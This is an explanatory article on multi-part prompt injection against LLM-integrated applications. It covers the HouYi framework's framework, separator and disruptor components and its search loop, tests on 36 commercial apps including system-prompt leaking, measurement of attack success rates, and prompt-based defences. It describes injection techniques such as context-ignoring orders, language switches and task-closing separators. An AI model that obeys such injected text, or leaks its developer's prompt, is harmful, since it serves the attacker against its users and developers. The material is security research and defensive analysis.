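# Multi-part prompt injection attacks: how they are structured, how they are tested on real applications, and which designs resist them

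## How an application's instructions and its data end up in one text

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker writes text that the software passes to the model as material to work on, but the model follows it as an instruction. Such software, called an LLM-integrated application, puts a user's input or fetched content (web pages, emails, documents) into a prompt, sends the prompt to a language model and acts on the answer. Mail assistants, support chatbots and coding tools all work this way. The early attacks of 2022 were often a single command. Since 2023, researchers have described injections with several parts, each with its own function, and attacks that run through several stages, and they have tried them on commercial products. These attacks work because of how applications build their prompts.

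### Assembling the prompt

For example, a program might summarise restaurant reviews. Its developer has written standing instructions, called the system prompt, that tell the model to sum up the reviews in three neutral sentences. A user asks whether Restaurant A suits a family dinner, and the program fetches twenty reviews of the restaurant from a public website. The model needs the instructions, the question and the reviews to answer, so the program joins them into one text.

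A program usually combines its instructions and data into one text with a chat template. It keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some text. The roles are "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person's questions, "assistant" for the model's earlier answers, and often "tool" for content that the program has fetched. The template turns this list into one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, according to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*. Control tokens mark where one role stops and the next starts. The interface shows the user separate messages, but according to Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, the program concatenates them all, and the model processes the whole text again at every turn.

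The control tokens are a convention that a model learns in training. Mistral and Zephyr, two chat models with the same base model, use different tokens, and each performs much worse with the wrong set. An older guide, Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, states that language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles".

So the twenty reviews are in the same token sequence as the developer's instructions, separated by a few markers. Any token in the fourteenth review can influence the answer, just as any token in the system prompt can. The markers label the reviews, but no mechanism forces the model to treat the text after a marker only as data.

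Vendors train models to respect the role labels. OpenAI ranks the roles for when instructions conflict, with system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. This ranking is a rule of behaviour that the model "is instructed to" apply, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Training makes the model likely to follow the rule but cannot guarantee that it will. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from a text's style than from its role marker.

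Removing every imperative from the reviews would be a poor fix, because it would discard much of what the user wanted to know. Honest reviewers often tell readers to skip the fish, book ahead or avoid Sundays, and the model has to report these as opinions.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The target task is what the application is meant to do, in this case write a neutral summary. The injected task is what the attacker wants it to do instead or as well.

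In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types a message that gets the review program to print its confidential system prompt or write an essay at the developer's expense. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in content that the application will read later. AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025) gives the example of a restaurant owner who posts a review addressed to the model. The model then recommends the poorly rated restaurant to a user who has done nothing unusual.

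*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) observes that the user thus moves from attacker to victim. One planted review can reach every user whose program fetches it, with no further work by whoever planted it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it targets agents, applications in which the model can take actions such as sending mail.

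Many people use "jailbreaking" for the same thing, and OWASP's own usage has changed. Its *LLM01*, an early entry in its list of application security risks, gave jailbreaking as another name for direct injection. The later *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines it as a form of injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols entirely.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that introduces a classification of injections called PIAtlas, distinguishes jailbreaks from injections more clearly. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content that the model learned to refuse. An injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user, so without such instructions there is no injection, however the attacker phrases the text. One attack can do both, but many do only one. The restaurant owner wants a friendly recommendation, which no safety training forbids,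 so his review is an injection and not a jailbreak. Someone who coaxes a model with no system prompt into explaining something dangerous has carried out a jailbreak but not an injection. This distinction is more useful to developers because it implies that a model that is excellent at refusing harmful requests may still be easy to inject, since the injected task need not look harmful.

### The formal statement

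Damianakis and Psounis write a model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user message and d is a set of data segments (d₁, d₂ and so on), such as retrieved documents, web pages or tool outputs. The model should follow s and u and treat d strictly as data.

The attacker contributes the injected text x, a string of k tokens from the model's vocabulary V. An operation T(C, x) puts x into u for direct injection, or into one of the segments dᵢ for indirect injection. The model then produces a response R. A judge, written JUDGE(R, O), returns true if R meets the attacker's objective O in violation of the application's policy, and false if it does not. The attacker looks for the x that brings this probability as high as possible:

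Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R is a response drawn from LLM(T(C, x)).

In the review program, s is the instruction to write a neutral summary, u is the question about a family dinner, and d₁ to d₂₀ are the reviews. The owner's text x is in one of the reviews, say d₁₄. His objective O is a summary that recommends Restaurant A.

Under this definition, if the owner posts false praise with nothing addressed to the model, it is ordinary review fraud rather than prompt injection. The summary may be too favorable, but the model has still treated the review as data. For an injection, the attacker must construct x so that the model treats it as an instruction with authority.

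The formula uses the best x, but a tester can try only a small fraction of the possible strings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁰ strings of 50 tokens. If an application withstands a thousand known injections, the attacker's best probability of success may still be far higher than anything the tester measured. The number of possible strings is also a reason to study how injections are built, because a tester who knows their parts can search among ways of combining them instead of sampling strings blindly.

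### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Brodt and colleagues credit the programmer Simon Willison with coining "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. The paper on HouYi, an injected prompt built in three parts, later used the same analogy.

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose the review website has a search box that finds reviews by restaurant name, and its code builds the SQL command by pasting the visitor's text between two single quotation marks. A visitor who searches for O'Brien's breaks the command by accident, because the database engine reads the apostrophe after the O as the closing quotation mark and tries to process the rest of the name as part of the command. An attacker can type a quotation mark on purpose, add a command of his own, and may be able to copy or alter the entire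 database.

Parameterised queries solved this by sending the command and the data separately. The program first gives the engine the command with an empty slot for the name. The engine parses the command, which fixes what it will do. The name then goes into the slot as a value that the engine never parses, so an apostrophe in it can't change the command. The developer doesn't have to recognise malicious input or guess what an attacker will try.

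In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against expecting a similar fix for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, acknowledges that both attacks make a system execute data as an instruction. But a database engine inherently handles instructions and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that existing difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as they can SQL injection.

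SQL's formal grammar reserves positions for values, and nothing in those positions can act as a command. English has no such positions, so a model can follow a sentence even when it is inside quotation marks or under a label that marks it as a review. The database engine also keeps values away from its parser, but the developer cannot keep the model from interpreting the reviews, because the application needs the model to interpret them.

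David C's claim that a model makes no distinction between instructions and data is a little strong, because training on role markers makes a successful injection less likely. He knows of that training and regards it as an attempt to overlay the two concepts on a technology that lacks them. No training has yet ruled out prompt injection the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection.

SQL injection and prompt injection also differ in how predictable they are. Brodt and colleagues compare several kinds of injection and class the outcome of SQL injection as deterministic and that of prompt injection as non-deterministic. A malformed SQL command has the same effect each time it runs on the same database. A model normally samples its answer from a range of likely ones, so the owner's review may take over one summary and not affect the next. A developer therefore learns little from seeing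 an attack fail once.

Since he sees no complete fix, David C advises developers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for him. The developer's task is then to limit what the deputy can do, with safeguards outside the model that behave the same way every time. If the review program can only print a summary, the planted review can only make that summary misleading. If the program can also access the user's mailbox and payment card, the same review could do much more harm. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, it may be a poor use for a language model.

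### Attack success rate

Because outcomes vary, researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model carries out the injected task, as judged by a stated criterion. The rate depends on both the attack and the criterion.

Suppose a tester plants ten different injected reviews, one at a time, and runs the program five times with each. Two work in all five runs, four work in exactly one run, and four never work. That makes 14 successes in 50 runs, a rate of 28%. For the same runs, the rate is 60% if the tester counts a review as successful when it works at least once, and 20% if it has to work all five times.

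The gap follows from simple probability. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, a formula that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, apply to jailbreak testing. The chance of success in every attempt is pᴷ. For five attempts:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in five | Success in all five |
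|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

Which column matters depends on whether the attacker can retry. Success in all five runs shows that an attack is dependable. But an attacker who can retry easily needs only one success, and in indirect injection each user's request is another attempt. If a thousand people a day ask about Restaurant A and the planted review works 1% of the time, about ten of them get the recommendation the owner planted.

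In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, CAISI measured how retries affected attacks on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate over five injected tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, practically all would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The average must therefore include some attacks that nearly always work and others that hardly ever do, so the formula for repeated independent attempts applies only to one attack at a time.

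Published comparisons often judge methods by different criteria. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a jailbreaking study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study counted the best of 392 responses to each request for its own method, but only a single response for the rival. With a 1% chance of success per try, 392 tries produce at least one success 98% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to prompt injections.

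The judge can distort the measured success rate too. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of jailbreaks at 96.0% with a judge that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases, and at 2.7% with a language model that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. A similarly crude judge for the review program might count an attack as successful whenever the summary names Restaurant A, even if the summary warns people against it. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the expected measured rate is the true success rate times the share of real successes that the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures that it wrongly passes. If the owner's review works 5% of the time, and the judge catches every success but also passes a tenth of the failures, the expected measured rate is 14.5%, nearly three times the true rate.

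## HouYi, an injected prompt built in three parts

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested early single-command injections, which people had found by trial and error, on ten commercial applications. Nearly all the injections failed. The researchers used the reasons for these failures to design HouYi, which builds an injected prompt from three components and searches for a combination that works on a given application.

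### The pilot study

The researchers chose two applications from each of five categories: chatbots, writing assistants, code assistants, business analysis and creative generation. They gathered three kinds of injection from earlier papers and blog posts. A bare command just adds the attacker's request to the input. An escape-character injection puts line breaks or tabs before the request so it looks like a separate piece of text. A context-ignoring injection tells the model to ignore what came before. The researchers call the bare command "direct injection", although all three kinds are direct in the usual sense.

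Each kind carried three harmless requests: print a short greeting, name the capital of the United States, and repeat the prompt. The researchers ran every combination five times. They counted the greeting and capital requests as successful if the output contained the right answer. They counted the prompt request as successful if the output departed in any way from the application's normal function, and they did not check whether a printed prompt was genuine.

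Testing three kinds of injection with three requests on ten applications gave 90 combinations, of which 13 worked. Twelve were on the two chatbots, which printed the greeting and named the capital in every run with all three kinds of injection. The other was on a tool that generates web pages, which printed the greeting in four of five runs after a context-ignoring injection. The request for the prompt failed on all ten applications.

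Liu and colleagues report partial successes on two of the ten applications in their introduction but mark three in their results table, and they do not explain the difference. None of the three is convincing. A chatbot is meant to answer questions, so the injected task was also the target task. The web tool returned a page with the greeting on it, which is close to its normal job, and the researchers call this a weak indication of success.

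### Why the attempts failed

The paper describes one failure in detail, on a decision-analysis application with the alias DecisionAI. A user types a decision, such as whether to do a PhD. The application rephrases it, lists arguments for and against, and assesses whether it is feasible.

The researchers typed their injections into DecisionAI in place of a decision. Its rephrasing step removed the quotation marks from a bare command and the line breaks from an escape-character injection, and DecisionAI then listed pros and cons as usual. When the researchers told it to ignore its instructions and print the greeting, it wrote an analysis that had little to do with the greeting. When they told it to ignore its instructions and repeat its prompt, it stalled, returned a server error and used up one of their analysis credits.

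Liu and colleagues concluded that many applications give the model the user's text as data to analyse. DecisionAI, for example, treats whatever the user types as a decision to weigh, whereas an AI interview application answers a question about its favourite colour. Some applications responded to the context-ignoring injections by writing about the word "ignore". Nothing forces a model to treat the user's text as material for the task in the developer's prompt, but it usually does, and an attacker has to overcome this tendency.

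Other attempts failed because some applications accept input or display output only in a set format, which accidentally filters out injections. In manual trials on the web-page tool, a context-ignoring injection could succeed once the researchers also specified a format for the answer. This suggests that the model was already vulnerable to the injection, but the front end had not displayed the result.

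Time limits had a similar effect. A tutoring application, for example, may clarify a question and then solve it, with a time limit on each step. If an injected request makes the model write a long answer, the step can time out and the user never sees the answer.

Failures of the last two sorts are weak evidence that an application is safe. A strict format or a short time limit may hide the model's answer from the attacker without making the model any harder to inject. If the application also acts on the model's output, for instance by sending a message, the injection could do damage even if the attacker never sees the answer.

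### The three components

Liu and colleagues wanted the application to stop treating the attacker's request as data. They looked for text that would close the application's task, the way an attacker's quotation mark closes the developer's text in SQL injection. They thought a general order to ignore the context was too weak, because the application's longer and more specific instructions outweigh it. Such an order also isn't tailored to those instructions.

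The framework component looks like normal use of the application. It helps the input meet any format requirements and keeps the application working as usual, so that it produces and displays an answer. In a successful attack on DecisionAI, the framework was an ordinary question about doing a PhD.

The separator component is meant to end the application's context, much as a quotation mark ends a string in SQL injection, so that the model treats what follows as a new instruction.

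The disruptor component contains the attacker's request. In the DecisionAI attack, the attacker asked for advice on writing a phishing email, with the answer given as three advantages. The application then showed the advice in its list of pros. The researchers considered the format essential because it allowed the front end to display the answer.

These names are easy to mix up. The separator disrupts the context, while the "disruptor" carries the request, which Damianakis and Psounis call the payload. The HouYi paper uses "pre-constructed prompt" for both the framework and the developer's own instructions. It also lists a request to add a fixed word at the end of the answer as a framework in one table and a disruptor in another. A component is therefore best identified by what it does in a particular prompt.

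### Three families of separator

Syntactic separators use characters such as line breaks. These separate passages in ordinary writing, and Liu and colleagues reasoned that they could break up a prompt in the same way.

In another family, the attacker writes the framework and separator in one language and the disruptor in another. The researchers reasoned that a model keeps contexts in different languages somewhat apart, so the switch creates a natural break. They could not check this directly because they had no access to the models inside the applications.

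Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, suggest instead that the models they tested gave too much weight to unfamiliar tokens, but they did not measure this either. They used a modified HouYi on three small models that they had fine-tuned only to summarise product reviews. On average, 10% to 25% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model, and some of the successful ones were in other languages or a mixture of languages.

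Semantic separators use the meaning of their text to make the application's task seem finished. They may ask the model to explain the result it has just produced, name the specific task it should now drop, or announce an additional task. Liu and colleagues expected a new request to follow more smoothly once the earlier task seemed complete. These separators have to fit the application, so the attacker must first find out what it does.

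The separator in the successful DecisionAI prompt combined line breaks, a change of language and a general order to ignore the previous instruction. Such orders had failed on DecisionAI in the pilot study, but the new prompt also had a realistic framework and asked for an answer in the right format. One success isn't enough to tell which of these changes mattered. Liu and colleagues later compared the three families of separator on 36 applications.

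They also expected other kinds of separator to turn up. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections by which part of the text the attacker changes to make the model comply. In their comparison, HouYi covers manipulated instructions, imitation of trusted formatting, changes of language and demands about the form of the answer, but not invented scenarios or social engineering, such as a false claim of authority. Of the 4,663 attack templates they labelled from public benchmarks, 29.5% used social engineering and 13.6% used a scenario. A tester who relied on HouYi alone would miss these attacks.

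### How HouYi searches

HouYi works in three phases. In the first, context inference, it takes example questions from the application's documentation, submits them and records the answers. A language model then generates a description of the application's purpose, the kind of questions it takes, and any format its inputs and outputs follow, based on these exchanges. This description only approximates the hidden instructions, but the attacker can use it to design the injected prompt.

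In the second phase, prompt generation, HouYi uses a language model to write the framework and separator. It bases the framework on example questions that produced valid answers, favoring those with short, repeatable answers because long answers are more likely to cause errors. To get a separator, it gives the model the inferred context and a description of one separator strategy. The disruptor depends on the attacker's goal. HouYi joins the three components and submits them as one input.

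In the third phase, feedback, a language model judges whether the injection succeeded, and HouYi chooses the next attempt accordingly. The paper sets out this loop as Algorithm 1. It starts with a test question that has a short, known answer, and with no framework or separator at all. An invented run might go like this:

| Attempt | Framework | Separator | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
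| 1 | none | none | test question | fails |
| 2 | example input A | syntax | test question | fails |
| 3 | example input B | change of language | test question | succeeds |
| 4 | example input B | change of language | repeat the system prompt | succeeds |
| 5 | example input B | change of language | write a long email | fails |
| 6 | example input C | meaning | write a long email | succeeds |

After a success, the loop saves the prompt, keeps the framework and separator, and moves on to a new request. After a failure, it keeps the request and replaces both the framework and the separator. It picks the new framework at random from inputs that the application has already handled properly, and takes the next separator strategy in turn. (The paper's overview gives a different account, in which feedback changes the separator and the disruptor.)

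Starting with an easy question makes sense because the tester learns whether the application will follow injected text at all before trying anything difficult. But the loop makes poor use of its failures. It discards the framework and separator from attempt 5, even though they may have worked and the email may just have taken too long to write. It also changed two things at once between attempts 2 and 3, so the tester doesn't know which change helped.

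The loop also drops a combination after one failed trial, so a combination that works 20% of the time has an 80% chance of being dropped after its first trial. Algorithm 1 sets no limit on the number of attempts, so a tester has to add one for applications that resist the attack.

HouYi's Algorithm 1 keeps one current prompt and judges it only as a success or failure. Suri and McCrae describe HouYi as a genetic algorithm, but a genetic algorithm would keep a population of prompts and combine the better ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own injections, is closer to a genetic algorithm. It keeps a leaderboard of attempts with their success rates, and a language model diagnoses the target system before revising or combining those attempts. When recent changes stop helping, the program forces a new strategy.

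Any such search depends on its judge, since a wrong verdict misdirects it. In the code that Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) released, the judge is a language model that answers a yes-or-no question about the output. Suri and McCrae found model-based scoring costly and "often inaccurate", and for one of their two requests they instead checked whether a fixed word appeared at the end of the answer. This kind of check is repeatable and needs little computation, but it only suits requests whose successful result is known in advance.

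The released code includes a toy application that translates English into French. In a logged run, the framework is a question about how to translate a greeting, and the disruptor is a request for a sorting program. The model translates the greeting and then writes the program. Read literally, the German separator is an instruction to take note of the earlier question, although a separator is supposed to end the earlier context. The attack still worked, but the log has no comparison run without the separator, so the request might have succeeded on its own.

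Another example in the same release, which simulates the writing assistant Writesonic, has a flaw that testers should check for in their own code. It assembles the application's full prompt but sends the model only the injected text. The model never receives the developer's instructions, so the injection has nothing to override. The flaw doesn't affect the researchers' tests on the live product, which went through the product's own interface.

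### What a black-box tester can learn

Liu and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who can type anything into the application's public interface and read its answers and documentation, but can't see the system prompt, the application's structure or the model behind it. They leave out attacks through web pages and other outside content, so HouYi as published is a direct injection method. An attacker could also put its components in a document that the application reads, since Damianakis and Psounis treat how an attacker writes the text as separate from where it enters the prompt.

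A tester can learn from outside what the application is for, what formats it uses, and how often a given injection changes its output, and may be able to guess the underlying model. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, set up 60 test services on six models and tried to extract the prompt from each. They then gave the extracted prompt to all six models and picked the one whose answers most resembled the service's. They identified the correct model 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

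Learning why an attack failed is much harder. If nothing appears on the screen, the model may have ignored the request, a filter may have blocked it, or the answer may have been too slow or in the wrong format. These causes need different fixes, and a developer with the application's logs can often identify the cause when the tester cannot.

A successful request for the system prompt is also hard to interpret. If DecisionAI responds with a paragraph of instructions about weighing pros and cons, the developer may have written it, or the model may have made it up, since a model can easily produce a plausible prompt for an application like this. Liu and colleagues therefore asked the service providers to confirm the HouYi findings.

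When a provider won't confirm an extracted prompt, repeating the extraction can give some evidence that it is real. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a model is less likely to have invented a prompt if many different requests produce the same text. They sent up to 105 requests per prompt and trained a small model to estimate whether an extraction was real from how closely the answers agreed. In tests on prompts they already knew, its high-confidence estimates were right more than 90% of the time for every model they highlight except Alpaca-7B, for which the figure was 80%. They note that extractions from commercial services generally can't be verified because the companies keep their prompts secret.

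Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, faced the same difficulty with 1,200 applications on six platforms. Where they could find contact details, they asked the developers for confirmation. Otherwise, they sent the same request ten times and counted a leak only if at least seven answers agreed in meaning and two researchers independently accepted the result. By these standards, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked their prompts.

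The seven-in-ten rule removes invented prompts that change from run to run, but a model could also invent much the same prompt each time, especially if the application's purpose is obvious. The two reviewers might notice this, but they did not have the original prompt, which is needed to confirm whether the text is real.

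## HouYi tested on 36 commercial applications

Liu and colleagues then ran HouYi against 36 commercial applications. They counted 31 (86.1%) as vulnerable, and ten vendors confirmed the findings. This figure depends heavily on what counts as a success, but the paper lists results for each application, so anyone can recount under stricter criteria.

### How the researchers ran the test

All 36 applications, including the ten from the pilot study, came from Supertools, an online directory of AI tools. The researchers required only that an application used a language model and was open without a waiting list. The set is varied, from a meditation app to a travel planner, but it is not a random sample of the market.

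They connected HouYi to each application's API, the interface through which other programs can send it requests. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the framework components and judged the answers during the search. HouYi then tried five kinds of request, which the researchers call exploit scenarios:

| Scenario | What the request asks for | Applications with at least one success | Applications with five successes in five runs |
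|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt leaking | the system prompt | 13 | 12 |
| Code generation | a standard sorting program | 31 | 29 |
| Content manipulation | a fixed word at the end of the answer | 31 | 29 |
| Spam generation | an email that asks people to register at a website | 31 | 27 |
| Information gathering | text that persuades users to give their age | 31 | 27 |

The researchers ran each injected prompt five times and checked the results by hand. They did not count server errors as successes. They classed an application as vulnerable if it had at least one success in any scenario. They reported the successful injections to the vendors and named only Notion, Writesonic and Parea, whose vendors had confirmed the problem and agreed to publication. The paper uses aliases for all the other applications.

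### Recounting the 31

If an application counted as vulnerable only when at least one scenario worked all five times, the total would fall from 31 to 29, with EngageAI and TripPlan dropping out. In 27 of the 31 applications, every run the paper records succeeded.

Five successes in five runs is still a small sample, since an injection that works 55% of the time will pass this test about once in twenty tries. The runs also seem to repeat prompts that HouYi had already selected, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many prompts it tried first. A real attacker can search too, so the results are a fair guide to whether someone could inject these applications, but they don't show how much effort it would take.

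Prompt leaking is harder to count because the results table has a dash in this column for 18 of the 31 vulnerable applications. The caption explains the dashes as "non-applicability", and Liu and colleagues suggest that some applications have no conventional system prompt to leak. A finance chatbot may not need one, and a program that answers questions about uploaded documents may rely on those documents instead. But the table also has dashes in every scenario for the five applications that resisted the attacks, so a dash can also mean a failed attack. If every dash in the column is a failure, HouYi extracted a prompt from 36% of the applications tested. Its success rate is much higher if most of the applications with dashes had no prompt to leak.

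The most serious problem is that some of the requests were normal use. In the pilot study, the researchers acknowledged that chatbots are meant to answer questions. In the main test, they counted the same two chatbots, ChatPubData and ChatbotGenius, as vulnerable, with five successes out of five in every scenario except prompt leaking. Two more applications, GPTChatPrompts and PiAI, have equally broad descriptions. One offers conversation "for various purposes" and the other is a general companion. Neither has a recorded prompt leak. Without these four, HouYi succeeded on 27 of the remaining 32 applications, or 84%.

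Some specialised applications raise the same doubt. EmailGenius writes emails, and the spam scenario is a request for an email. AIwithUI generates code for web pages, and one scenario is a request for code. The developers may have forbidden these particular uses, but an outsider can't tell without seeing the system prompts.

A baseline would settle much of this. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in long inputs, has a "no attack" condition that measures how often a model meets the attacker's goal without an injection. On an email-summary task with one small DeepSeek model, this happened 2% of the time, compared with 36% for the benchmark's "naive attack". For HouYi, a tester could type each of the five requests into the application without a framework or separator. If EmailGenius still writes the spam email, that result should not count as a success for HouYi.

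The paper's results allow these counts:

| Criterion | Applications | Share of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in any scenario | 31 | 86% |
| Five out of five in at least one scenario | 29 | 81% |
| Five out of five in every scenario with a recorded result | 27 | 75% |
| At least one recorded prompt leak | 13 | 36% |
| Five out of five in all five scenarios | 10 | 28% |
| Vendor confirmed the finding | 10 | 28% |

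The 13 prompt leaks are the most convincing cases, because none of these products normally reveals its developer's instructions. A leak also gives the vendor something definite to check, which may be why nine of the ten confirmations concern applications with a recorded leak. But HouYi could probably inject more than 13 of the applications. A mind-mapping tool that prints a sorting program, for example, is clearly no longer doing its intended task, even if it doesn't reveal its prompt.

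The comparison with the pilot study is better evidence for HouYi's design than its overall success rate. HouYi succeeded on eight of the ten pilot applications. Five of these, including DecisionAI, had withstood every injection in the pilot. The comparison is uneven, because most of the requests were different and HouYi could keep revising its prompts, while the pilot used a fixed set. Some of the improvement may come from making more attempts.

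### Writesonic and Parea

Liu and colleagues describe two attacks in detail. In the first, they used a change of language as the separator and got Writesonic to print its system prompt. They describe Writesonic as a writing assistant, but the leaked prompt is for a customer-support chatbot. It instructs the model to answer from supplied material, favour the company in any comparison with competitors, and decline unrelated questions.

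The researchers built their own version of the product from the leaked prompt to show that a competitor could do the same. They asked both versions questions such as the capital of the United States and found the answers strikingly similar. This is a poor test, since most models would answer such a question similarly whatever their prompt. The developers' confirmation that the prompt was genuine is far stronger evidence.

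How much a leak harms the developer depends on what is in the prompt. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) extracted system prompts from 219 chatbots on public websites. Of these prompts, 76% were minor variations of default templates and contained nothing sensitive, so leaking them does little harm. But among the applications that leaked their prompts to Yang and colleagues, 1.6% exposed access secrets. One popular travel planner had the key to its map service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

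The second attack was on Parea, which rewrites a user's question so that ChatGPT answers it better. The framework was an ordinary question. The separator was a request to explain the revision, which made the rewriting task seem finished, and the disruptor that followed was a request for a sorting program. Parea's developers acknowledged the vulnerability and said they were already working on prompt injection.

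Parea was free to use, so its developers paid for whatever the model wrote. Liu and colleagues estimated the possible loss at $259.20 a day:

- 90,000 tokens a minute at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens costs $0.18 a minute.
- $0.18 a minute for the 1,440 minutes in a day comes to $259.20.

This is the most an attacker could cost Parea under these assumptions, and nobody observed such a loss. The 90,000-token figure comes from OpenAI's published rate limits, so the estimate assumes attackers use the full allowance every minute of the day and leave nothing for real users. Someone who sent 1,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost Parea $2.

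The paper's introduction mentions possible losses of millions of dollars. At $259.20 a day, one application would lose about $94,600 a year. All 31 together would lose about $2.9 million, but only if attackers kept every one at the limit all year.

A flood of ordinary questions costs the developer just as much as a flood of injected prompts. But prompt injection gives the attacker free use of a general-purpose model, and therefore a reason to send the requests. Limiting how much each user can send would reduce the loss in both cases, without the developer having to recognise an injection.

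### The five applications that resisted

Liu and colleagues attribute three of the five failures to specialised models. StoryCraft writes stories, StartGen builds product websites and CopyBot writes promotional copy, and the researchers say each uses a model made for its task instead of a general-purpose one. If a model can only write stories, a separator cannot make it write a sorting program.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper offers no evidence for it, and the researchers tested the applications from outside. They also list customer service among the three applications' tasks, but none of the descriptions in their appendix fits that task. Training a model for a narrow task also doesn't necessarily make it safe. The models that Suri and McCrae trained only to summarise product reviews still carried out some injected requests.

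The fourth application, GamLearn, turns lessons into games. It parses, refines and reformats the model's output before showing it to the user. The fifth, MindGuide, produces guided meditations using a language model and a text-to-speech model. Liu and colleagues write that MindGuide is hard to inject "without carefully devised exploit prompts", but they do not claim that it is secure.

A developer who sees a result like this needs to know whether the attack failed because of a restriction they chose to limit what the model's output can do, or because of a side effect of some other decision. A side effect may disappear with the next update.

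GamLearn's code may accept only a question and four short answers and discard everything else, or it may just tidy up whatever text it receives. With the strict version, only those fields can reach the user even if an attacker fully controls the model, though they could still contain false or offensive text. If the code only tidies up the text, an attacker who learns the expected format can fit a request into it, as HouYi did with DecisionAI by having the answer written as a list of advantages.

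MindGuide's speech output seems to be an obstacle to the attack only by accident. Reading text aloud doesn't stop the model from following an injected instruction, and the company might remove the obstacle if it added a transcript.

The partial failures among the 31 vulnerable applications look accidental too. DecisionAI and MindAI each produced the spam email and the request for users' ages in only one of five runs, because long answers broke their limits on length and format. EngageAI and TripPlan did not handle errors from the model's API properly, so they displayed the error message instead of an answer when a request exceeded the token limit. Fixing that bug would make both applications easier to inject as well as more reliable.

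### Which separators worked

Liu and colleagues tested three reduced versions of HouYi to find out how much each family of separator contributed. One used only syntactic separators, another only changes of language, and the third only semantic separators. They ran each version five times on each application and compared which applications each version could inject.

The full version of HouYi found more vulnerable applications than any reduced version. Of the three reduced versions, the semantic one did best and the syntactic one did worst. The language version came in between, but it succeeded on one application that neither of the other two could inject. Several applications withstood the syntactic version. The researchers suggest that some of them strip out special characters or tell the model to disregard them, while others treat the text after a line break as more data.

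The order of the three separator families is believable, since a semantic separator refers to the application's own task and a line break doesn't. But the families overlap too much for the test to show why each one works. The paper's example of a language separator, the German one from the DecisionAI attack, also contains an order to ignore the previous instruction. The semantic family includes both separators that tell the model to drop a specific task, which Damianakis and Psounis classify as cancelled instructions, and separators that ask it to explain its result, which they classify as extensions of the task.

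The researchers also did not test a version of HouYi that kept the framework and the request but dropped the separator, so the results don't show how many applications needed a separator at all. The full version had three separator families to choose from, so part of its advantage may come from having more chances to succeed.

### Defences written into the prompt

Many developers first respond to prompt injection by changing the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested six simple defences from public guides, five of which change the prompt. In the restaurant review program, they would work like this:

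- **Instruction defence:** the developer adds a warning that the reviews may contain instructions and that the model should not follow them.
- **Post-prompting:** the reviews come first and the developer's instructions come after them, so the model reads the real task last.
- **Sandwich defence:** the developer's instructions appear both before and after the reviews.
- **Random sequence enclosure:** the program puts the reviews between two strings of random characters, which an attacker can't predict.
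- **XML tagging:** the program puts the reviews between tags that label them as user input. It can also escape the characters that form tags, so that nobody can write a closing tag inside a review.
- **Separate evaluation:** a second model, with its own prompt, looks for attacks in the reviews before the first model sees them.

Liu and colleagues report that HouYi got past all six defences, but they don't say how many attempts it took or give success rates with or without the defences. Without those rates, readers can't tell a defence that cut successful attacks from 90% to 5% from one that had no effect. They do state that the defences reduce older kinds of injection. A different group, led by Yupei Liu, complained in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* that existing work was "limited to case studies", and this part of the HouYi paper shows why that is a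 problem.

The design of these defences alone gives good reason to expect them to be incomplete. Escaping stops an attacker from closing the tag, but HouYi's semantic separators do not need to close it. Repeating the developer's instructions makes them more prominent, but the model may still follow the attacker's instead. The second model used for separate evaluation also reads the attacker's text, so it can make mistakes too.

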